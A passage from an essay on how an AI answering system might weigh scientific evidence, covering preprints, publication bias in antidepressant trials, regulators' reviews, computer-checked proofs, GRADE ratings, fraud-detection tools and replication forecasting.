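The same paper is also a reason for caution. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional computing power for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In a March 2022 preprint, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model that outperformed one four times as large. A rule against preprints would have excluded the mistaken advice, but it would also have excluded the correction until NeurIPS accepted it later that year.

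A paper can be out of date by the time a journal publishes it. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its paper on the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a reviewed version that September. The reviewers prompted the company to explain more about how it had trained the model, which was useful to other researchers, but DeepSeek had released newer models by the time the reviewed version appeared. If a user asks what current systems can do, an answer based only on reviewed papers will often describe systems that developers have already replaced.

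Waiting for peer review is also less useful in machine learning than in medicine. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted, so a preprint that no conference has accepted may have been unlucky. For questions about AI, a developer should therefore admit preprints by default and look for code or data that other teams have used to get the same result. A paper with neither deserves much less confidence, whoever wrote it. Waiting is easier to justify for a medical claim that could lead someone to take or stop a drug. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, has made a similar distinction. Vzglyad quotes him as saying that a crazy theory of cosmology does no lasting damage if it leaks out.

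### Whether readers understand the label

A developer who admits preprints with a label assumes that users will trust a labelled claim less. Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2022) tested this in five studies with non-scientists in Germany and the United States. When participants read only that a finding came from a preprint, they found it as credible as one from a peer-reviewed article. When the researchers added a short explanation of what preprints are and how peer review works, participants rated the preprints as less credible. A shortened version also lowered the ratings.

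Chelsea Ratcliff and colleagues found much the same with news. In April 2021 they gave American adults an article about unpublished research on COVID-19 vaccines. Some versions said the study was a preprint, and some used more cautious language about the findings. Mentioning the study's preprint status had no effect, and participants' explanations showed that many didn't know what the word "preprint" meant. Cautious language did have an effect, but readers of those versions also trusted the scientists less and were less willing to be vaccinated.

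So the word "preprint" has little effect on readers' trust unless the answer explains it. The explanation can be a single sentence, such as "No journal has accepted this study yet, so independent experts may not have checked it." These experiments tested written summaries and news articles, and people might respond differently to a chatbot they can question. They also measured whether trust fell, not whether it fell by the right amount. By the earlier calculation, a reader should trust a typical preprint somewhat less than a published study, but shouldn't dismiss it.

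If an AI explains the limits of each preprint but presents published findings as plain facts, users could also become too confident in the published findings. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that when they put warnings on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe false headlines without a warning.

Before labelling a preprint, the system should look for a published version and cite that instead, or use the latest version of the preprint if there isn't one. It should then check whether reviewed studies already answer the question. Dozens of published studies already cover acetaminophen, so the pregnant woman would lose little if the answer left out a new preprint, unless its design was much better. But in the first weeks of an outbreak, a preprint may be the only study of a treatment, and leaving it out would give the user a less accurate picture of what researchers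 know.

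## Finding evidence that never reaches a journal

Accepting preprints helps only with studies that somebody has written up. Researchers abandon many studies before writing them up, especially ones with disappointing results. Positive results therefore reach print more often than null or negative ones, a tendency known as publication bias. Statistical offices and drug regulators also produce evidence that they never intend to submit to a journal.

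### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

Measuring publication bias requires a list of every study, published or not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs. A company seeking approval must register the trials it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will measure success, and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The company therefore can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency.

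*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
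| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but a reader of the journals would have found only 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. Requiring a minimum share of studies to support a claim works well against flukes, but it would not have revealed this discrepancy. Eleven of the articles highlighted a different result after the drug had failed on the outcome that the company chose beforehand, and nine of those left out the failed outcome.

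Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). It came to 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the FDA's data on all the trials, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. By the FDA's figures, the effect averaged 0.37 in the published trials, which had 9,115 patients, and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, which had 3,449. Weighting each figure by the number of patients gives the overall result:

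$$\frac{9{,}115 \times 0.37 + 3{,}449 \times 0.15}{12{,}564} \approx 0.31$$

The missing trials therefore account for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way authors reported the published trials accounts for the rest. Finding the missing trials would have corrected only the rise to 0.37.

A chatbot that relied on the journals would be slightly wrong about the size of the benefit. If patients' improvement follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo 61% of the time, compared with 59% for an effect of 0.31. The chatbot would be badly wrong if it told a user that nearly every trial had succeeded. It would be right to say that the drugs work better than placebo. Psychiatric News reported that Turner and colleagues' analysis found this for each drug.

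The system can't correct for unpublished trials by reducing every published effect by the same percentage. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Published results overstated the effect by 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. For antidepressants in anxiety disorders, The Pharmaceutical Journal reports an overall overstatement of 15%.

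Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Researchers had accurately published 47% of the trials that weren't positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. By then, medical journals had begun to require authors to register trials in advance, and Congress had made companies post results. These changes probably helped, though the study can't separate their effect from that of the bad publicity the earlier findings brought.

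A journal search can still be misleading for vilazodone, one of the newer drugs. The FDA reviewed seven trials, two positive and five negative, but the manufacturers published only the two positive ones. A chatbot that required two independent papers would have accepted the drug's benefit without finding any of the negative trials. The effect was 0.28 in the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. When Turner's later team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the journals and the FDA disappeared for the newer drugs as a group. That is only weak reassurance, because the comparison excluded all five unpublished vilazodone trials.

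### Studies that nobody wrote up

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors had withheld the failed trials or journals had refused them. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) distinguished the two by following 221 experiments run by a US programme between 2002 and 2012. The programme put researchers' questions to representative samples of Americans. Reviewers had approved every proposal, and the programme required large enough samples, so a null result couldn't simply be blamed on a bad study.

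About 60% of the experiments with strong results were eventually published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Most of the difference arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the results written up, about 57% of the null ones and 63% of the strong ones were published, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When Franco and colleagues asked researchers why they had not written up their null results, 15 of the 26 who gave details said they thought such results had no chance of publication. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples. A system searching the literature would find those two papers but not the better experiments that contradicted them, and including preprints would not help, because nobody wrote those experiments up.

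If strong results are three times as likely to be published as null ones, the system should divide the published odds of a strong result by three. A published ratio of nine strong results to one null result would then imply an actual ratio of three to one. In the antidepressant trials, however, the published odds of 48 to 3 were about 15 times the real odds of 38 to 36, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the field.

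Twenty-seven studies of acetaminophen found harm and nine found no link. The same correction would turn that into an even split. But publication bias could hardly have produced all 27 findings of harm. If each study of a harmless drug had a 2.5% chance of falsely finding harm, researchers would have had to run about 1,080 studies to get that many.

An AI system can look for missing studies in public registries, where researchers record a study before they know its result. If a registry lists ten completed trials and only four appear in journals, the answer should mention the other six. Clinical trials now have good registries, but registration is much less consistent for observational studies and laboratory work, so the system often can't determine how many of those are missing.

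### Papers that leading journals rejected

Journals reject some important work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 either changed beyond recognition or never appeared.

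The 14 manuscripts that later drew the most citations had all been rejected by at least one of the three journals, 12 of them before any reviewer saw them. This sounds damning, but the journals accepted so few papers that chance could do the same. If editors had picked 62 of the 819 eventually published papers at random, the chance that they would have missed all of the top 14 is

$$\left(1 - \frac{62}{819}\right)^{14} \approx 33\%$$

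So the result shows that the journals weren't especially good at spotting the most cited papers, not that they avoided them. On the whole they judged fairly well. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and manuscripts that reviewers scored lower received fewer than those they scored higher. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

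Being cited doesn't make a paper right, and Siler and colleagues had no measure of whether the rejected papers were right. Editors may also have good reasons to reject a sound paper. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the BMJ, pointed out that an excellent biotechnology study might fall outside a clinical journal's scope.

A rejection without review is even weaker evidence against a claim than a rejection by reviewers. Editors reject about 80% of submissions to *Science* without review, according to the University of Vermont. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a 2026 essay, describes such a rejection as usually one editor's quick decision about novelty, fit and likely interest. It also notes that editors of the same journal agree only modestly about the same submissions.

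The publication rule only requires publication somewhere, and four-fifths of the rejected manuscripts did appear elsewhere, so these rejections mostly cause delay. The rule permanently and wrongly excludes any sound manuscripts among the 189, but nobody has checked how many of those were sound. An AI system can do little about a manuscript its authors never made public. If they posted it, the system should treat it like any other preprint and ignore a rejection unless it can read the reviewers' reasons.

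### Regulators' reviews and official statistics

When a user asks how well a drug works, the system should look for the regulator's review as well as the papers. The FDA publishes its medical and statistical reviews of the drugs it approves, so anyone can check which outcome the company promised to measure and how it turned out. If a paper and the review disagree about that outcome, the system should normally prefer the review, because FDA statisticians had the raw data, which the journal's reviewers probably didn't have.

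The system needs the regulator's review itself, because the decision to approve a drug may not show that reviewers disagreed. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statistical reviewer had concluded that the trials didn't provide substantial evidence of a benefit. Regulators' reviews also cover a narrow range of questions, with little on diet, education or most drug uses for which the maker never sought approval.

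Official statistics usually show how common something is or how it has changed, and government agencies often publish them directly, as they do with monthly unemployment rates. Monitoring by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified autism in about one in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 and one in 31 in 2022. Those figures are good evidence that recorded diagnoses have risen, but a chatbot shouldn't trust a claim about the cause just because the count is official.

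Governments sometimes publish false or unreliable figures too. In 2009 Greece told the European Union to expect a budget deficit of 3.7% of its economy that year, then raised the figure to 12.5% after an election. The EU's statistical office later put it above 15%. In Britain, so few households were answering the main employment survey by 2023 that the statistics office suspended its usual estimates.

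For an official statistic, an AI system should check whether the office publishes its methods and response rates, whether it can release figures without a minister's approval, and whether an outside body audits it, instead of relying on peer review. The system should use the latest revision and give its date. It should also use the whole series where it can, because a campaigner can make almost any trend look alarming by choosing the starting year.

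### Proofs that a computer or other mathematicians have checked

A mathematical proof isn't an empirical claim, so the publication rule doesn't strictly apply to it. But users ask chatbots whether someone has solved a famous math problem, and a developer who requires journal publication for other claims may be tempted to require it here too.

Relying only on journals would have worked badly for the Poincaré conjecture, a problem from 1904 about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. In November 2002, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted on arXiv the first of three papers that proved it. He never submitted them to a journal. Specialists spent several years working through his terse arguments, and a journal first published a full account of the proof in 2006. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered him its $1 million prize in 2010, although its rules normally require refereed publication.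 He declined it.

Trusting arXiv would have worked badly too. In April 2002, seven months before Perelman's first paper, the British mathematician Martin Dunwoody posted his own proposed proof of the Poincaré conjecture there, and other mathematicians soon found a gap. Both proofs were preprints by serious mathematicians, but only Perelman's survived scrutiny by people trying to find a mistake. For a proof without a journal's approval, a system could require that several independent specialists have worked through it and said publicly that it is correct.

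Specialists can't do that quickly for hundreds of papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them from an unreleased AI model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

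OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on its construction. Treating the three as separate evidence would have counted one mistake three times. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but a later report credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

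About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 216 don't have a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

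Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Omitting them does less harm than leaving drug trials unpublished, because a failed trial is evidence against the drug, while failures on other problems don't weaken a correct proof. The failures do matter for proofs that nobody has checked. If the model had wrongly classed just 1% of the roughly 3,600 other problems as solved, about 36 false proofs could have ended up in the release.

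A Lean check removes most of that doubt, provided the system does more than look for a Lean file. A programmer can leave a step unproved by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean will still process the file, though it will give a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI release of ten results contained no such gaps. The system should run the file, confirm that it has no gaps or added assumptions, and compare the formal statement with the claim in English. That last step is the hardest to automate. If a mistake in a definition means that no object can satisfy it, Lean will accept any statement about all such objects, because there are none to contradict it.

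Passing the check doesn't show that a result is new or important. OpenAI also says it used Lean to verify its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay institute's prize problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination. A chatbot could reasonably have told its users the same. For the unformalised manuscripts, it should say that OpenAI claims a proof and no independent check is available, unless it can name a specialist who has checked the proof.

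### Keeping out advocacy and fabrication

One objection to accepting evidence that hasn't been peer reviewed is that peer review at least makes it somewhat harder to pass off unreliable work as sound. Campaign groups, companies and governments publish reports that look like research, and anyone with a language model can invent a convincing study in minutes.

Journals also publish advocacy and fabrication, as the 11 antidepressant articles and the Surgisphere papers show. But unpublished material is probably much worse on average, so the reply is right about the danger. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 unpublished claims are sound. A model that judges them by how convincing they look might accept 90 of the sound claims and 180 (20%) of the unsound ones, so only a third of the claims it accepted would be sound. If it required a check that still accepted 90 sound claims but only nine (1%) of the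 unsound ones, 91% of the accepted claims would be sound. These numbers are invented, but they show why the exception should depend on a check that is hard to fake.

The check also has to come from someone other than the person making the claim. FDA statisticians reanalyse a company's data, and a computer can recheck a proof no matter who wrote it. A think tank's report or a company's white paper normally gets no equivalent check. The system can follow the report's references to the original data and cite those, but it shouldn't treat the report as a substitute for publication. This will exclude some true claims, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to accept every report that looks professional.

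Forgers could still imitate the sources that qualify. A document with an FDA letterhead may be fake, and scammers who hijack journals could also copy a statistics office's website. The system should download a review or data series from the agency's own site and run the Lean file itself, rather than accept a screenshot or a user's summary.

An AI system must also distinguish an official body's evidence from its political messages. When President Trump warned pregnant women about Tylenol (acetaminophen) in September 2025, the FDA wrote to doctors the same day. It described an association between the drug and autism but said that nobody had established a causal relationship and that other studies had contrary findings. A system that accepted anything from the US government could have relied on either the warning or the letter. A system that accepted only evidence would still have to go back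 to the studies, because neither statement adds new evidence about the drug.

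## Weighing studies by quality instead of admitting or rejecting them

An AI system that goes back to the studies still has to decide how much to trust each one. Under the publication rule, a survey of 60 students counts as much as a trial of 6,000 patients if both passed peer review. Quality weighting instead gives each study influence in proportion to its reliability, and peer review becomes only one reason to trust a study more. Medical reviewers have worked this way for decades, mostly by hand.

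### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

The standard method in medicine is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers use it to rate all the evidence on one outcome together, so the same trials might earn a high rating on whether a drug relieves pain and a low one on whether it damages the liver. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe four ratings. Reviewers who follow Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) would read them roughly like this:

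| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely to be close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

The reviewer first rates the certainty of the evidence by study design. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do, normally start at low, because people who take a drug may differ from people who don't. According to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's medical research council, each further factor can move the rating by one or two levels, but not below very low.

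Five problems can lower the rating. The researchers may have designed or run the studies badly (risk of bias). The results may differ more than chance would explain (inconsistency). The studies may cover people, doses or outcomes other than the ones in question (indirectness), or have too few participants to give a precise answer (imprecision). Studies with disappointing results may not have been published (publication bias).

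Reviewers can also rate observational evidence higher if the effect is very large, if larger doses go with larger effects, or if the likely biases would hide the effect rather than create it. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains that the last reason also applies to findings of no harm. If every plausible bias would exaggerate a harm and the studies still find little or none, reviewers can be more confident that there is no important harm.

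On acetaminophen, a reviewer would start with a rating of low, because the studies of child development are observational. The claim that the drug causes autism could then drop to very low, since the association disappears among siblings. A careful reviewer would probably leave the claim of no harm at low, because the biases don't all point the same way. Mothers who need a painkiller may have had children at higher risk anyway, which would make the drug look harmful and so supports a higher rating for the claim of no harm. But unrecorded over-the-counter use would tend to hide a real harm.

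The rating also depends on what the reviewer wants to be certain about, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes that choice part of the method. In the Swedish study's conventional analysis, autism was 0.09 percentage points more common among exposed children, or about one extra case per 1,100. Evidence too weak to show that acetaminophen has no effect might still be good enough to show that any effect is small, which the pregnant woman would probably find more useful.

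### Checking a trial for bias and for fabrication

Reviewers judge the first of GRADE's five problems with a risk-of-bias tool. RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, covers randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers rate each as low risk, some concerns or high risk. For non-randomised studies they use ROBINS-I, which puts much more emphasis on differences between the groups.

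*Emotional regulation and music engagement*, a review of music therapy, uses the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2 to rate a 65-participant trial of a music app, and finds "some concerns" in three of the five areas. It rates at least two other trials from their abstracts alone, although abstracts seldom explain how researchers randomised participants. A chatbot that can't get past a paywall should leave the rating blank rather than base it on the abstract.

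Risk-of-bias tools do not check whether the trial took place as described. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, argue that these tools miss trials with invented data or fatal mistakes, and offer a separate tool to find them. They started with 76 possible checks and narrowed them to 21 after trying them on 50 Cochrane reviews, surveying more than 130 experts in each of two rounds, and holding a series of meetings. Three of the 21 concern retractions and similar notices, five the trial's conduct and transparency, two its text and figures, and 11 its results.

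A "yes" to any check marks a possible problem, and the reviewer then judges, with no fixed threshold, whether the trial raises no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues advise reviewers to exclude trials with serious concerns and to calculate the result both with and without trials that raise some concerns. Weighting studies by quality still requires deciding which to admit, because a study with invented data deserves no weight, however well its authors describe the randomisation.

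Forty people tried a draft of the tool, and 37 of them thought their own verdicts were reasonable. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the tool detects fabricated trials or wrongly flags genuine ones.

INSPECT-SR also doesn't require the raw data, which may limit what it can find. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in trials submitted there. He judged 26% of the trials fatally flawed when he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, but only 1% when he had just the manuscript. Some of the gap may come from which authors the journal asked for data, but a chatbot almost never has the spreadsheet.

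### Journal rank

Weighting each study by its journal's prestige would be much quicker, because an AI system would need only one number per journal.

Björn Brembs's review *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018) found little sign that higher-ranked journals publish more reliable work and several signs of the opposite. Protein structures in the most prestigious journals had more errors than those elsewhere. Early studies linking genes to psychiatric traits exaggerated the effects more when they appeared in higher-ranked journals. In neuroscience, statistical power had no clear relation to journal rank. Brembs, a neurobiologist, is a long-standing critic of journal rankings, and some of these correlations are weak, but anyone who wants to weight studies by journal prestige needs evidence that prestige predicts reliability.

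Later work hasn't supplied that evidence. In 2022 Michael Dougherty and Zachary Horne analysed 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences, along with 190 replication attempts. They tested whether a journal's impact factor predicted accurate statistical reporting, strong evidence or successful replication. It was a weak and inconsistent predictor, and higher impact factors sometimes went with worse results. Citation counts were no better at predicting these outcomes.

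One likely reason is that leading journals prefer surprising results, and surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with. In the unbiased example from the replication section, a positive study raised the chance that a claim was true from 20% to 71%. If the chance had started at 5%, the same study would have raised it only to 34%. A journal that prefers surprising results could therefore publish more false findings than another journal with equally careful editors.

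Other shortcuts for judging studies may also fail. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another in the SCORE project. A system should therefore check whether a journal reviews its papers but ignore the journal's rank.

### Multiplying the odds by the strength of a study

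GRADE's ratings are useful for a whole body of evidence, but a system may need to compare two single papers. Pauker's version of the PPV formula does this by multiplying the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, a number that reflects the strength of the study. Suppose three claims each have odds of 1 to 4 of being true (a probability of 20%), and each has one paper in its favour.

The first paper passed peer review. It has the same power (0.5) and bias (0.2) as the biased example in the replication section, so its ratio is 2.5 and the probability rises to 38%.

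The second paper is a preprint. Its authors preregistered the analysis, recruited enough people for a power of 0.9, and introduced no bias. Its ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%.

A paper mill fabricated the third paper and got it into a peer-reviewed journal. The mill would have reported a positive result whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

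| Paper | Publication rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, power 0.5, bias 0.2 | Admits | 2.5 | 38% |
| Preregistered preprint, power 0.9, no bias | Excludes | 18 | 82% |
| Fabricated, in a reviewed journal | Admits until retraction | 1 | 20% |

The publication rule excludes the only claim that is more likely true than false. The assumptions in this example favor the preprint, though. If the preprint's power and bias had matched the reviewed paper's, its ratio would also have been 2.5.

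Someone must still choose how likely a claim has to be to count as reasonable. If the cut-off is 50%, only the preprint's claim qualifies. At 30%, the reviewed paper's claim does too. At 10%, all three qualify, including the one supported only by an invented study, because that claim was 20% likely to be true even without the study. Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires only suggestive evidence, which is most naturally read as a low cut-off. GRADE users would also have to choose a cut-off, since none of its four ratings means "reasonable".

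A developer could add a condition on the likelihood ratio, such as requiring the evidence to at least double the odds. The invented study would then fail. But the developer would still need the cut-off on probability. A claim that contradicts basic chemistry might start at odds of 1 to 10,000. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 would easily meet the new condition, but the claim's probability would still be only about 0.2%. The developer should probably set both thresholds higher for claims that could lead someone to stop taking a medicine.

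Multiplying the ratios of several studies is also risky, because it assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose a system gave a ratio of 2.5 to each of the 27 studies that Prada and colleagues counted as finding harm from acetaminophen. On the same assumptions, each of the 13 that found no link or a benefit would have a ratio of 0.53. Starting from odds of 1 to 4 that the drug causes harm, the system would end up with odds of about three million to one. If the studies share a flaw, such as ignoring differences between mothers, most of that confidence is unjustified. Rating the body of evidence as a whole, as GRADE does, avoids this mistake.

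### Predicting which findings will replicate

A study's power is often easy to estimate, but its bias is not. An alternative is to have people or a trained program predict whether the finding would replicate, and use the forecast as a measure of reliability.

Researchers usually collect human forecasts through surveys or prediction markets. In a market, people trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price estimates the probability of success. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) summarises four early projects with 103 findings. The markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 73% of cases, counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. Traders overestimated the replication rate by an average of 14 percentage points.

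Later results were somewhat weaker. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets and surveys on classic psychology experiments. Market forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey forecasts at 0.26, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 in the earlier projects. With only 28 studies, these figures are uncertain, and the survey correlation could easily be due to chance.

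SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used markets and surveys, and another had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, both achieved a median AUC of 0.76 when checked against only 37 replications. This means that, given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasters would have rated the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time.

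Forecasters did less well at predicting which findings from COVID-19 preprints would replicate. Nineteen of 29 replications succeeded, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 66% of the time. Participants with experience of evaluating research classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%. Neither group clearly beat the 66% baseline, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

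A program that matched the best human forecasts could rate millions of papers. A Metascience 2019 conference abstract described a model that predicted replication as accurately as prediction markets, with an AUC of up to 0.78 on new studies. But SCORE then tested three automated systems, and Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems couldn't distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

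The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition open to any automated method, including language models. It scored each team by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the first round, described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), none of the ten teams beat 0.25 on 132 claims. The organisers then gave the teams the first-round results to learn from, and all 15 teams in the second round beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of 15 teams did so in the third round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour.

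Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that a useful method would have to score below 0.20 consistently. A forecaster could score 0.20 by sorting the claims into two equal groups, one in which 72% replicate and one in which 28% do, and giving each claim its group's rate as the forecast. The teams' models came fairly close to that separation at the extremes. In the third round, 61% of the claims in the top fifth of the forecasts replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth.

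These forecasts can go into the odds calculation. Overall, 46% of the third-round claims replicated. Relative to that baseline, a score in the top fifth multiplied the odds of replication by about 1.8, and one in the bottom fifth roughly halved them. In the second round, a top score multiplied the odds by about 2.9. These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the organisers picked each team's best set of forecasts after seeing the outcomes. A forecast still seems useful for deciding which study to examine first, but too weak to decide whether a claim belongs in an answer.

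Language models can also simulate an experiment's participants instead of judging the paper. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, did this for 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model's F1 score for predicting whether a study had replicated was 77%. If successful replications count as the positive cases, predicting success for every study would have scored 78%.

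### Whether language models recognise strong evidence

A chatbot that weighed the evidence itself would have to adjust its estimate by the right amount after reading each study. Researchers working on automated fact-checking have mostly avoided this problem. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) lists judging the credibility of papers among the field's unsolved challenges.

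In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested the skill directly with hypotheses from three areas of biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a line of cancer cells. The model read up to 16 short summaries of related experiments, each with its result and usually a measure of its statistical strength. It then gave the probability that another, unseen experiment had supported the hypothesis.

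Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than always answering 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low. A low starting estimate might be sensible outside the test, since most drugs have no effect on most genes, whereas Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half had support. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

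The models also adjusted their probabilities too much in response to each new result, and this finding doesn't depend on their starting estimates. The worst, a small open model answering without reasoning first, moved its probability about eight times too far. The two leading models also moved theirs too far, but by less. A model with this fault would give a single striking study too much weight, as the publication rule does.

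Igoe and colleagues improved the small model by training it on thousands of these hypotheses and rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82, better than both leading models. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the model still gave sensible probabilities in that area but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses there. Most of the researchers work for the company that built the trained model, though they have released the data and code for others to check.

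A chatbot has a harder task because it reads whole papers, whose authors may have left out an awkward result or overstated a conclusion. Igoe and colleagues' summaries have no such flaws, and the researchers suggest testing missing details and conflicts of interest in future. Their results support using a leading model to rank the evidence for rival claims, but not to give users a probability that a claim is true, such as 70%, unless the developer has checked such figures against known outcomes.

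### Objections to quality weighting

Assessors often disagree, even when they use the same method. In *Smaller hamstrings autograft size after primary ACL reconstruction*, a review of knee surgery, the reviewers could lower a GRADE rating for risk of bias if more than 75% of the studies were at high risk. In *Additional Effects of Manual Therapy to Exercise on Pain and Function*, a review of knee arthritis, the threshold was 25% of the participants. The same evidence could easily lose a level under one rule and keep it under the other. In 2020, Silvia Minozzi and colleagues had four reviewers apply RoB 2 to the same trials. Agreement on the overall verdict was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

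In the odds calculation, an assessor who set the reviewed paper's bias at 0.1 instead of 0.2 would give its claim a 49% chance of being true, and one who set it at 0.4 would give it 29%. With a cut-off of 40%, only the first assessor would mention the claim.

But raters agree more when they use a structured method. In 2013 Reem Mustafa and colleagues asked people to rate evidence first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7. The publication rule looks more consistent only because the disagreement happens earlier, among reviewers whose reports the user never sees. An AI system could also rate the evidence several times under different reasonable assumptions and tell the user when the rating changes.

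The second objection is that rating trials is slow. Wilkinson and colleagues' testers took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and the tool's developers recommend two reviewers. A review of 46 trials would therefore take two reviewers a total of 69 hours, before anyone had assessed bias or combined the results. Nobody can do that while a user waits for an answer, but an AI developer can reuse the ratings in published reviews and commission new ones for the questions that users ask most.

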